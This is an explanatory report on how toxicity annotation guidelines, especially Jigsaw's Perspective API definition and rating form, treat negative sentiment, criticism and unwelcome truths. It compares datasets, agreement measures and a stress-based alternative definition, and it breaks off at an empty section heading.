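# How annotation guidelines define toxicity, and where they leave room for negative sentiment

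## Negative sentiment, harm and the job of an annotation guideline

An annotation guideline is the set of written instructions, definitions and examples that raters follow when they label text. Researchers and companies use guidelines to build collections of labelled comments, which they then use to study online discussion and to train classifiers, programs that apply the same labels to new comments. Raters are usually people who label comments one at a time on a web page, though some newer projects use a language model that follows the same definitions.

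Many guidelines define some form of harmful speech, commonly called toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for comment moderation, defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. Other guidelines define offensive language, abuse or incivility. Negative sentiment, by contrast, is an unfavourable feeling or evaluation expressed in a text, whether or not the text attacks anyone. A patient who writes angrily about a cancelled appointment expresses negative sentiment, and so does a reviewer who pans a book. Whether raters also label these texts "toxic" depends on the few lines that define the term and on how raters interpret them.

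### From a definition to a label

Raters are given a definition, a question and a fixed set of answers. Sometimes the definition is part of the answers, as in the rating form of *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), which describes each level of toxicity. The prompts in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which uses language models as raters, follow the same pattern. The model reads a comment from a news site and a question about how toxic it is, then answers with one of four letters, which stand for not toxic, hard to say, toxic and very toxic. Another version of the prompt adds the comment being replied to, with an instruction to rate only the reply. There is no separate option for a comment that is harsh but harmless. The model, like a person using the same form, has to decide whether harshness amounts to rudeness, and its answer shows only the rating it chose.

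People read the same comment differently, so most projects collect several ratings and combine them. Suppose six out of ten raters call an angry comment toxic, and all ten call a death threat toxic. A majority rule labels both comments toxic. Recording the fraction of raters who chose "toxic" gives scores of 0.6 and 1.0, and whoever uses the data can then choose the threshold for harm.

Other rules tilt the result one way or the other. In *AustroTox* (2024), a collection of comments in Austrian German, a comment counts as not offensive only if the votes for "offensive" come to no more than half the votes for "not offensive", so two votes for "offensive" outweigh three against. *SemEval-2013 Task 2* (2019), a shared task on sentiment in tweets, leaned the opposite way. Five raters per sentence marked the words that carried an opinion, and only the words that all five had marked were kept.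 *Ruddit* (2021), a collection of Reddit comments, avoids yes-or-no labels. Its raters choose the most and the least offensive comment from a small set, and each comment's score is the proportion of times raters chose it as most offensive minus the proportion of times they chose it as least offensive. The scores rank comments from −1 to 1 without requiring raters to say whether any given comment is offensive.

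Project leaders also filter the raters. *Ruddit* used about 5% of its data as check questions, which the researchers had labelled themselves beforehand, and discarded all the work of anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 70%. Such a check removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones who read the definition differently from the researchers.

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement among raters. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. It accounts for how common each label is and can be used when different raters have labelled different comments.

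*Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of toxicity detection in software engineering, concludes that clear definitions make labels more accurate and consistent but don't remove subjectivity. It also describes a trade-off between broad definitions, which risk catching benign language, and narrow ones, which may miss implied toxicity. Its borderline example is a developer who calls something a "pain in the ass". Some guidelines would flag the profanity, but another reader would take the phrase as an ordinary way of calling a technical job difficult.

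### What sentiment guidelines count as negative

Sentiment research has its own guidelines, which define negative language broadly. In *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, Mohammad (2016) objected to the usual practice of simply asking whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral, because it leaves raters unsure how to label sarcasm, quotations and plain reports of bad events. He proposed asking what kind of language the speaker is using. His list of negative language includes criticism, judgement, a negative attitude, doubts about someone's competence or a claim's validity, failure and negative emotion. Sarcasm, ridicule and mockery have a separate answer option.

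Under the notes to the question, raters should choose the answer that most people would agree with and ignore whether they share the speaker's view. Mohammad's example is the tweet "Evolution makes no sense", which is negative language whatever the rater believes about evolution. The label therefore doesn't depend on whether a statement is true or fair, so a well-founded accusation is as negative as a slander.

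Mohammad also wrote a longer questionnaire that separates what the short one combines, with questions on the speaker's emotional state, the main target of the opinion, the speaker's attitude to that target, and how most people regard it. "Mugabe killed millions during his rule" doesn't indicate the speaker's feelings, so the emotional state is "unknown". In "Sorry to see Mugabe kill so many civilians", the target is Mugabe and the speaker's attitude to him is negative. The questions distinguish despair about one's own life from contempt for another person, which can get the same mark on a single scale. However, the longer questionnaire is more complex, and Mohammad warns that crowdsourced raters may fail to tell the questions apart and that detailed instructions can backfire.

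In guidelines written for practical use, the purpose shapes the definition of negative sentiment. In the examples in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a complaint about an hour on hold to customer service is negative, and so is a viewer's disappointment with a film's weak plot. *A Deep Learning System for Sentiment Analysis of Service Calls* (2020) aims to find dissatisfied customers. Its negative tag covers emotions ("I hate the system"), attitudes, evaluations ("your service is the worst") and bad facts that someone else caused, such as a card that never arrived. The tag excludes a caller's statement that his wife has died and that he wants to remove her from his dependents, because a call centre can do nothing about a death, though few people would call the statement neutral.

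### One pool of raters, two definitions

*Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) draws the clearest contrast between negative sentiment and toxicity. One pool of raters labelled comments on the Icelandic blogging platform blog.is, using a separate definition for each property. Negative sentiment meant dissatisfaction, criticism, anger or disappointment. Toxicity meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable behaviour that might make users feel unwelcome or discourage them from taking part, and raters were told to look for insults, aggressive language and content likely to incite conflict.

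Criticism and anger appear by name under sentiment but not under toxicity. However, the toxicity definition, as described in the paper, does not explicitly exclude any kind of speech. A rater could still decide that blunt criticism is "likely to incite conflict", at least on a subject people already argue about.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, first labelled about 800,000 comments for 25 tasks, among them sentiment, toxicity, hate speech and eight emotions. Then 170 volunteers checked a selection of these comments, each working on one task at a time. For each task, the researchers selected 1,200 comments: 100 drawn at random and used for every task, 600 that the model had given the highest rating for the behaviour in question, and 500 that it had given the lowest. The volunteers answered yes or no, except on sentiment, where they chose between positive, neutral and negative. The researchers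 stressed personal judgement in the instructions and told volunteers that there were no strictly right or wrong answers.

Alpha was 0.52 for toxicity and 0.61 for sentiment (0.64 in the paper's running text). The toxicity figure is low given that the model had placed most of the comments at one extreme or the other. Raters agreed more on whether a comment was angry (0.67) or sad (0.68), although only 49 comments had two or more labels for sadness. The team recruited most volunteers through Facebook groups, with advertisements about fighting hate speech and toxic behaviour, so people with a strong interest in the problem may be over-represented. The web page also offered an optional comparison with the model's answer, which may have influenced some raters to agree with it.

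Friðriksdóttir and her co-authors don't report how often the two labels fall on the same comment, and only the 100 shared comments were candidates for both tasks. Einarsson, Friðriksdóttir and Arnardóttir (2024), in *The Icelandic Sentiment Corpus (Hotter and Colder)*, released the individual labels, so anyone can count the overlap, but on a very small sample. The authors report that one participant found it unpleasant to label only one property at a time, and they give the example that a comment can be positive in sentiment and still be hate speech.

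An earlier dataset from the same platform allows a rough estimate of how many negative comments are not toxic. In *Ice and Fire*, Friðriksdóttir, Simonsen and colleagues (2024) had three raters label comments in random order, using a definition of toxicity that mentions curse words, rudeness towards the other speaker and general offensive behaviour. They found that 142 of 760 comments (19%) were toxic and 258 of 673 (38%) were negative. If the two sets of comments resemble each other, as the random order suggests, at least half of the negative comments were not toxic, even if every toxic comment was negative.

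*Ice and Fire* also shows why raw agreement misleads. Its raters disagreed much less often about toxicity (9 of 73 doubly labelled comments) than about sentiment (34 of 125), but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly lower for toxicity (0.54) than for sentiment (0.58). Most comments were not toxic, so two raters would often have agreed by chance.

Totals alone may not show how often two labels apply to the same comment. In *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) had nine native speakers of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, label 13,717 YouTube comments for both abusiveness and sentiment. The annotators marked 7,680 comments as abusive and 7,633 as negative. With these totals, anywhere from 1,596 to 7,633 comments could have both labels. The share of abusive comments is high partly because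 Gaim, Song and colleagues began their selection with a list of seed words that included derogatory terms.

### Five grounds for calling speech harmful

A definition of harmful speech can be based on the words used, the speaker's intention, the target, the effect on readers, or whether the harshness is justified. These five criteria are this report's own way of comparing definitions, and most guidelines combine several of them.

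A comment's words are the easiest thing to check, because they are on the page. But a definition based on them treats swearing at a person the same as swearing at a broken printer, and it misses hostility expressed in polite language. *AustroTox* addresses part of this problem by having raters mark vulgar passages separately, in both offensive and non-offensive comments.

Banter and attack differ in the speaker's intention, which a rater can only guess at. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts irony as toxic when the speaker uses it to belittle, but not when a friend says "You're so smart" to someone who has just dropped a cup. A stranger reading a single comment may be unable to tell whether it is friendly or belittling.

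Negative sentiment may target a person, a group, a work, an act or a situation. If a definition of toxicity requires the target to be a person or a group, it excludes rage at an institution's failings and contempt for a bad film, provided that raters can tell a person from that person's work. Jigsaw's definition depends on a comment's effect, namely whether it is likely to make people leave a discussion. Ren and colleagues praise that definition for shifting attention from a comment's content to how it is expressed and how it affects a conversation. But raters must then predict how strangers will react, and true statements also drive people away.

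Justification is the hardest ground to apply, since the rater would need facts from outside the comment. Ren and colleagues touch on it when they allow that "severe yet rational criticism" can offend without being toxic, but their grading system doesn't account for it. The system sorts toxic comments into 108 combinations of attack type, intensity, target and intent. Half of these, the ones with threats, incitement or extremely vicious language, automatically count as highly toxic. The rest start as low or medium depending on how direct the wording is, then move up or down with target and intent. Under these rules, the remark "Your clothes seem not quite worth the price" is slightly toxic whether or not the clothes are worth the price.

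### Six test comments

Six invented comments make it possible to try every definition on the same material.

| Name | Comment | Directed at |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | "The clinic cancelled on me again and I am fucking furious." | a situation |
| Sadness | "I feel worthless and nothing helps any more." | the speaker's own state |
| Criticism | "This article is badly researched and its main claim is wrong." | a work |
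| Harsh but fair judgement | "The minister lied to parliament twice and is unfit for office." | a person's conduct |
| Insult | "You are an idiot." | a person |
| Polite exclusion | "With respect, people from that country should not vote here." | a group |

We assume that the facts support the harsh but fair judgement. The verdicts on these comments, here and in later sections, are interpretations of a definition's wording, not scores from raters or classifiers.

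Under Mohammad's short questionnaire, the first five comments all use negative language. The polite exclusion is harder to classify because it has no angry or contemptuous words and opens with a courtesy. A rater who considers only the language might well answer that it is neither positive nor negative. The longer questionnaire would probably catch it, because an implicit clue to the speaker's attitude is enough there. Ren and colleagues rank a close parallel, "Companies shouldn't hire people from XX area", as high-risk toxic content despite its calm wording. A method that looks for harm by looking for negativity will miss harmful comments that have no negative tone.

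*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a paper on the corrective notes that users attach to posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, shows how the test works on a definition of toxicity. Its codebook classes a comment as toxic if the commenter personally uses "an insult, contempt, profanity, threat, slur, dehumanization, or comparably hostile expression". It explicitly classes civil disagreement, criticism, reports of other people's abuse and requests for moderation as non-toxic.

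Under this wording, the insult is plainly toxic and the sadness is not. The exclusion clause covers the criticism. It should also cover the judgement on the minister, though a rater might hear contempt in "unfit for office", and the codebook has no clause about whether an accusation is true. The angry patient's comment is more likely to be labelled toxic, because "fucking" is profanity and the definition does not require profanity to be aimed at anyone. The polite exclusion contains no insult, slur or threat, so it passes as non-toxic unless the rater decides that taking away a group's vote is "comparably hostile".

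## Perspective API's definition of toxicity and its rating form

Perspective API is a free web service from Jigsaw that scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and also scores related properties. Since 2017, news sites and platforms have used it to sort comments for moderators, warn people who are about to post something rude, and let readers filter what they see. Jigsaw's full definition of toxicity, given in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion".

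### Three adjectives and a predicted effect

The definition has two parts: a description of the comment and a prediction about how people will respond to it. Any one of the three adjectives satisfies the description, but read as ordinary English, the definition also requires the prediction to hold. A rude joke that everyone enjoys is therefore not toxic, and neither is a courteous remark that ends a conversation.

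"Insulting" would have been a narrower word than "rude", "disrespectful" or "unreasonable". An insult is aimed at somebody, while a comment can be disrespectful towards a flag, a court or a belief. "Unreasonable" is wider still, because it can describe a person's behaviour or the content of an argument. Someone who calmly insists that the moon landings never happened is making an unreasonable argument but insulting nobody. If raters apply the word to arguments, they have to judge whether a view makes sense, and they may be harsher on views they dislike. Under the same reading, an accusation that rests on good evidence would not count as unreasonable.

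People leave discussions for reasons other than insults, such as repetition, graphic detail, hopelessness or a lost argument. Under Perspective API's one-sentence definition, a comment that drives people away for one of these reasons is toxic only if it is also rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

Jigsaw's documents differ on who must be likely to leave a discussion for a comment to count as toxic. It is "someone" on the Perspective website, "people" in the version that *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* quotes, and "a user" on the rating form. Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, described its first model as scoring a text's similarity to comments that people had called toxic or "likely to make them leave a conversation". In that last version raters report their own reaction, whereas the others require them to guess how strangers would react. "Someone" is also a very low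 bar, since almost any comment on a divisive subject could drive one reader away. No version specifies whether the imagined reader is the person under attack, a bystander or a supporter of whoever is being criticised.

Toxicity ratings depend on who reads the comment. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 53% of participants' labels were "not toxic", 39% were slightly or moderately toxic, and 8% were very or extremely toxic, but participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. That figure includes disagreement about whether they were comfortable seeing a comment on any platform at all.

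*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* compared three groups of American raters on the same 25,500 news comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control group who identified as neither. In each comparison with the control group, average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on about 12% of comments, while average profanity ratings differed by that much on 0.8%. This is partly because toxicity had four levels and profanity three, so a one-point gap was easier to reach for toxicity. But recognising a swear word is also easier than predicting whether a comment will make someone leave a discussion. The control group rated some comments as more toxic than the other groups did and others as less toxic. Overall, it was slightly less likely than the LGBTQ group to call comments toxic, and its difference from the African American group was not statistically significant.

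### From "very healthy" to "not toxic"

The 2017 rating scale ran from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Raters for *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, an early collection of over 100,000 comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages, also judged whether each comment was a toxic or a healthy contribution. A scale between these two extremes has room in the middle, so a rater could think that a curt or gloomy comment did the discussion no good without calling it toxic.

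The later scale has four levels: very toxic, toxic, not sure and not toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* traces its form to annotation instructions that Lucas Dixon, then Jigsaw's chief scientist, wrote in 2018. Raters no longer have to decide whether a comment is good for the conversation, which simplifies their task. But the only option between "toxic" and "not toxic" is now "not sure", so a rater who is sure that a comment is unpleasant but harmless has no middle option.

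The researchers coded "very toxic" as −2, "toxic" as −1, "not sure" as 0 and "not toxic" as 1, which places doubt midway between "toxic" and "not toxic". They counted a comment as toxic if its average rating was below 0. If three of five raters choose "not toxic" and two choose "very toxic", the average is (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2, so the comment counts as toxic even though most raters chose "not toxic". If the two had chosen "toxic" instead, the average would have been 0.2 and the comment would not have counted as toxic.

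### The rating form, line by line

Nitesh Goyal and his colleagues at Google and Jigsaw printed the complete form in the appendix of *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. Candidates first practised applying the definitions in a screening test of 50 questions. They saw an explanation for each wrong answer and needed at least 75% correct to continue.

The form begins with a checkbox for comments the rater can't understand, with gibberish and "different dialect" among the examples. The next four questions are about profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. The toxicity rating comes last. No rule connects it to the earlier answers, but a rater who has answered "yes" twice may be reluctant to finish with "not toxic".

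The profanity question covers only the words used, so swearing in an exclamation counts as much as swearing at someone. The worked examples accompanying the form include "Good fucking lord", "That's fucking amazing! thanks for sharing" and "You're a real idiot, you know that". Showing harmless swearing alongside an insult with no swear word should help raters distinguish profanity from insults.

The insult question matters most for negative sentiment. It covers comments that are "inflammatory, stereotyping, insulting, or negative towards a person or a group of people". A comment only has to be "negative" to qualify, so a poor reference for a former employee would count, as would a factual account of a politician's failures. Raters are instructed to choose "yes" or "not sure" when in doubt, which rules out "no". Answering "yes" labels the comment an insult, even if it is only an unfavourable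 judgement of a person, but doesn't make it toxic.

The threat question covers both threatening language and encouragement of violence or harm, "including self-harm". Elsewhere, the paper defines a threat more narrowly, as an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on an individual or group. The form's wording includes telling someone to hurt themselves but not describing one's own despair, because that doesn't encourage harm. A cautious rater who sees "self-harm" might still choose "not sure" for such a comment.

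The identity question covers any "negative, discriminatory, or hateful comment" against a group because of race, religion, gender, nationality, disability, age, sexual orientation or a similar characteristic. Here too, a comment can qualify just by being negative, but only if it targets a group on one of these grounds.

The four toxicity levels combine descriptions of the comment with descriptions of its effect:

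| Level | The comment | Its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Very toxic | "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful" | "very likely" to make a user leave or stop sharing a perspective |
| Toxic | "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable" | "somewhat likely" to do so |
| I'm not sure | could be toxic, depending on the context | none given |
| Not toxic | "neutral, civil, or even nice" | "very unlikely to discourage the conversation" |

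The form's two toxic levels use the words "or otherwise" to join the description of a comment to its likely effect. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that this departs from Jigsaw's public definition, which requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. On the form, either is enough. "Otherwise" could also be read as presenting rudeness as one of several ways of driving people away, which would make the effect always necessary. Even on that reading, a perfectly polite comment can be toxic because of its effect alone.

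A "not toxic" comment must be both civil and very unlikely to discourage anyone. This leaves a gap for civil comments with a small but real chance of putting people off, which are neither "somewhat likely" to make them leave nor "very unlikely" to discourage them. Much ordinary criticism falls into this gap. It probably counts as "civil", but the phrase "neutral, civil, or even nice" runs from neutral to pleasant, and nothing in it makes clear that a comment can be unfavourable and still not toxic.

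### The other attributes

Perspective returns a separate score for each of its attributes, the properties its models are meant to detect. Most of these attributes come from the answers of paid online raters. Others come from *The New York Times*. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that the newspaper shared 16 million moderated comments with Jigsaw.

| Attribute | Definition in brief | Source of the labels |
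|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | comments of the kind that raters called "very toxic" | paid raters |
| Insult | insulting, inflammatory or negative towards a person or group | paid raters |
| Profanity | swear words and other obscene language | paid raters |
| Identity attack | negative or hateful towards someone because of their identity | paid raters |
| Threat | an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence | paid raters |
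| Sexually explicit | references to sexual acts, body parts or other lewd content | paid raters |
| Flirtation (experimental) | pickup lines, compliments on appearance, innuendo | paid raters |
| Attack on author (experimental) | an attack on the writer of an article or post | *Times* moderators |
| Attack on commenter (experimental) | an attack on a fellow commenter | *Times* moderators |
| Inflammatory (experimental) | intended to provoke or inflame | *Times* moderators |
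| Obscene (experimental) | obscene or vulgar language | *Times* moderators |
| Incoherent (experimental) | difficult to understand or nonsensical | *Times* moderators |
| Spam (experimental) | irrelevant, unsolicited commercial content | *Times* moderators |
| Unsubstantial (experimental) | trivial or short | *Times* moderators |
| Likely to reject (experimental) | overall likelihood that *Times* moderators would reject the comment | *Times* moderators |

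Severe toxicity uses the same ratings as toxicity but focuses on the worst comments, so it is less sensitive to friendly swearing. "Attack on author" is useful for criticism of published work because it at least refers specifically to the author, whom raters should distinguish from the article.

The newspaper's labels record editorial decisions, and moderators developed them long before anyone planned to train a classifier. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the *Times*, told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments had been tagged "inflammatory", and that finer tags would have been better. "Likely to reject" is even broader than "inflammatory", since moderators also reject advertisements, nonsense and one-word replies. A high score means that a comment resembles those the *Times* refused to publish. Such a comment may be harmless, and another newspaper might have printed it.

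### What a score means

In Jigsaw's documentation, a score represents how likely a reader is to perceive the attribute in the comment. Rieder and Skop note that this differs from severity. A mild insult that everybody recognises should score higher than a death threat in slang that half the readers miss. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* also describes models that predict the probability that an individual will find a comment toxic.

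However, a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven out of ten readers would object. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and that they correspond neither to agreement among raters nor to the amount of toxicity on a real website. An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, in such a balanced collection, exactly 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 are toxic. On a site where only one comment in ten is toxic, Bayes' rule gives

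0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21,

provided that toxic and non-toxic comments look the same in both places. About four in five comments with that score would then be false alarms. Researchers nevertheless often turned scores into yes-or-no labels at a cut-off such as 0.7, frequently without reporting the cut-off they had used.

The service also scores each text alone, without the previous comments or any information about the speaker and the person addressed, and it reads only the first 501 characters. This suits a definition based on a comment's words better than one based on whether the comment makes people leave the discussion, which depends on who is taking part. Conversation AI advised against automatic moderation in the early days because the models made too many errors.

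### The form and the six test comments

The table gives a plausible reading of the form for each test comment.

| Comment | Insult question | Other questions with a "yes" | Toxicity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | no, unless the clinic's staff count as a group | profanity | uncertain |
| Sadness | no, unless it covers remarks about oneself | none | not toxic |
| Criticism | doubtful, so "yes" or "not sure" | none | probably not toxic |
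| Harsh but fair judgement | yes | none | uncertain |
| Insult | yes | none | toxic |
| Polite exclusion | yes | identity | toxic |

The angry patient swears but isn't rude to anyone in the discussion, and most readers would probably feel sympathy. But the comment isn't "neutral, civil, or even nice", so a rater who starts with the description of "not toxic" may reject that label and choose the next level up. Sad comments are easier to classify because their wording is civil. The main risk is that a rater marks self-criticism as an insult, since the insult question covers negative language towards "a person" and makes no exception for the speaker.

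Criticism of the article is hard to separate from criticism of its author. "Badly researched" describes the article but also implies a fault in whoever did the research, and the instruction for doubtful cases favours counting this as an insult. The same rater can still call the comment civil on the toxicity scale.

The judgement on the minister is certainly negative towards a person. Its toxicity rating depends on whether the rater finds "unfit for office" disrespectful and whether the minister's supporters count among the users who might leave. The form has no question about truth, so the minister's two lies to parliament don't make a toxic rating less likely unless the rater knows about them and takes "unreasonable" to mean unfounded.

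The polite exclusion contains no rude word and could pass as non-toxic under the codebook for Weibo comments described earlier. Perspective's definition is based on a comment's effect, so a rater only has to imagine someone from "that country" reading it. Being told that one should not vote is a good reason to leave a discussion. Raters can also record the discrimination under the identity question, though a rater who considers only whether the comment is civil could still rate it wrongly.

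### Unwelcome truths and Jigsaw's reasons

If a parent shows on a school forum that the popular headteacher falsified exam results, some of the headteacher's admirers will leave the discussion. A definition based on a comment's effect on readers might therefore count accurate and important comments as toxic simply because they are unwelcome.

Under Jigsaw's public definition, the parent's comment isn't toxic even if it makes people leave, because it is neither rude nor unreasonable. This reply to the objection is weaker when the truth is stated bluntly, because many readers find any severe verdict on a person disrespectful. It fails on the rating form, where being likely to make people leave is enough by itself for a comment to count as toxic. The objection is therefore stronger against the labels that trained the classifier than against the definition on Jigsaw's website.

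Jigsaw had a practical reason for focusing on whether comments make people leave a discussion. According to Rieder and Skop, the project grew out of a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the world of video games. The team concluded that abuse silences people, and that moderation could protect free expression by keeping them in the conversation. It cited a Pew Research Center finding that 27% of American internet users had decided against posting something after seeing someone else harassed.

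The Pew figure describes people who kept quiet, so it supports the form's phrase about giving up "on sharing their perspective" better than it supports the phrase about leaving. It also concerns harassment, which is much narrower than rudeness or unreasonable argument. Jigsaw did not intend to suppress difficult subjects, and one of the project's stated values was "topic neutrality", the principle that people can discuss controversial topics in good faith.

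Hartmann and colleagues question the link between toxicity and people leaving a discussion. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the amount they read. They also cite observational research in which toxic conversations on Twitter produced larger and deeper reply trees than non-toxic ones. Toxic comments evidently attract some people, which undermines the idea that a text has one effect on all readers and that a rater could predict it from the text alone. But this evidence doesn't refute a definition that mentions "someone" leaving, because the target of an attack can leave while others gather to watch.

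### A rival definition based on stress

In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) propose defining toxicity by stress instead of by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. They attribute toxicity to the event of a particular audience interpreting a message in a particular context. The event is toxic if the audience perceives a violation of relevant moral or social norms and that perception causes stress. Under this definition, a vicious insult in Chinese is not toxic to a recipient who can't read it, and a joke that its author considers flattering can be toxic if the recipient experiences it as a violation.

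For a message *x*, a context *C* and an audience *a*, the proposal uses two numbers between 0 and 1: the perceived norm violation *ν* and the stress *σ* that results from interpreting the message. The toxicity for that audience is

*τ* = *g*(*ν*, *σ*),

where *g* never falls when either number rises, and is 0 whenever either number is 0. The product *νσ* meets these conditions, and so does the smaller of the two numbers. For several audiences, one can take a weighted average, *T* = Σ *w*ₐ*τ*ₐ, with weights that add up to 1.

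Requiring both components excludes much negative speech. A reader may find the sad test comment distressing, but if the reader sees nothing wrong in posting it, *ν* is 0 and so is the toxicity. Berezin and colleagues call this "necessary but non-toxic discomfort", a category missing from Jigsaw's form. A correct diagnosis or a deserved bad mark would also fall into this category.

Yet an unwelcome truth can still raise the toxicity score under this proposal, because *ν* measures the violation that people perceive, whether or not they are right. The judgement on the minister can serve as an example, with invented numbers and *g* as the product of *ν* and *σ*. Most readers see little wrong with it and feel little stress, so *ν* = *σ* = 0.1 and *τ* = 0.01. The minister's supporters are outraged, with *ν* = 0.8, *σ* = 0.7 and *τ* = 0.56. If supporters carry a tenth of the weight, overall toxicity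 is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.56 ≈ 0.07. Berezin and colleagues allow greater weight for people whom a message directly targets. If the minister and the supporters together carry half the weight and react alike, the result rises to about 0.29, although the facts about the two lies are the same.

Measuring stress is also harder than asking raters for an opinion. Possible measures range from hormone levels and heart rate to signs of tension in the replies, and the researchers acknowledge that stress that coincides with a message may have another cause. They leave the choice of measure, *g* and the weights to whoever applies the framework, and they do not test it on real comments in the paper. They also suggest that existing toxicity classifiers could estimate *ν* for an average context, which would bring in the judgements of whoever labelled the training data.

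### Closure and use in research

Perspective API remains in service until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to changes in AI capabilities, lower demand for a standalone tool and the company's wish to address new challenges. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026 and does not directly help users move to another service.

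Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques of the tool, and the researchers sorted the remaining 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to evaluate or compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering text before training language models | 29 |

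Of these papers, 140 (63%) used Perspective as a measuring instrument or filter, so its treatment of negative comments could directly affect their results. Some used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without acknowledging that Jigsaw had defined toxicity as something else.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes, so the scores changed while the definition stayed the same. Hartmann and colleagues cite a team that used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. After the closure, nobody will be able to run such a comparison on new text. Hartmann and colleagues therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets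 and asked Jigsaw to publish its model versions and annotation guidelines.

Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will outlast Perspective API because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised. Detoxify's developers warn that it tends to score profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

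## The Jigsaw datasets: personal attacks, toxic comments and unhealthy conversation

Jigsaw published much of the data its researchers collected while building Perspective API. The *Research* page on the Perspective website lists several public datasets of online comments. Paid raters labelled most of them, but they answered different questions. Some looked for personal attacks, some rated toxicity, and others decided whether a comment belonged in a healthy conversation. Lucas Dixon and Nithum Thain co-wrote papers on all three tasks, so the differences in wording don't come from a dispute between research groups.

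### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, studied personal attacks on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia, partly because the site has a clear rule against them. Raters read one comment at a time and answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They could tick these answers:

- an attack on the recipient of the message ("you suck")
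- an attack on a third party ("Bob sucks")
- an attack that the comment reports or quotes ("Bob said Henri sucks")
- another kind of attack or harassment
- no attack or harassment

The question doesn't define an attack, so raters had to work out a definition from the examples. All three examples are about a person, not a person's work or conduct. They also give no reasons for their judgments, which leaves open whether "Bob keeps deleting other people's sources" is an attack on Bob or a complaint about his editing. The fourth answer allows for attacks on groups or on nobody in particular. Raters recorded the target, but the researchers didn't use that information in their study.

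Wulczyn and colleagues tried several versions of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it favours questions about features that are easy to recognise. A question about swear words might well have produced even more agreement while measuring something else.

At least ten people rated each comment, and in a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority saw an attack in only 0.9%. To collect more examples, the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. A majority saw an attack in 16.9% of these. The full dataset has 115,737 comments, and by these percentages about 13,200 of its 13,500 attacks come from the blocked users.

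The same users also wrote some 65,000 comments that most raters did not call attacks. These users were probably often angry, since they were writing close to the time of a block. If so, raters saw a good deal of irritated speech that they did not consider an attack. But most comments had at least one dissenting vote, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.45 even with the best of the tested wordings.

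### The same website, a different question

For another dataset, raters judged the toxicity of comments from the same discussion pages. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) list the five possible answers in *Like trainer, like bot?*, from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". A toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". A healthy contribution is reasonable, civil or polite and somewhat likely to make the rater want to continue. The middle answer is "neither", with no description.

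Unlike the later rating form for Perspective API, this question is about the rater's own reaction. It also includes the effect in its description of a toxic comment, so a polite comment that drives people away is toxic on the Wikipedia scale only if the rater finds it unreasonable.

A comment can be toxic without attacking anyone, as when a long, unreasonable rant about an article's sources makes a reader want to leave. Raters may also see an attack as not toxic. A casual "you suck" matches the first example of an attack almost word for word, but a rater who finds it funny has no reason to call it toxic.

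Binns and colleagues compared the toxicity ratings of men and women. Agreement (alpha) was 0.49 among men and 0.47 among women, and women rated comments as slightly less toxic on average. Both figures are close to the 0.45 for personal attacks, so asking raters about their own reaction did not obviously produce more disagreement than asking about the text. The comparison is rough because the toxicity question had five levels, while the personal attack question came down to yes or no.

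### Six labels and a majority vote

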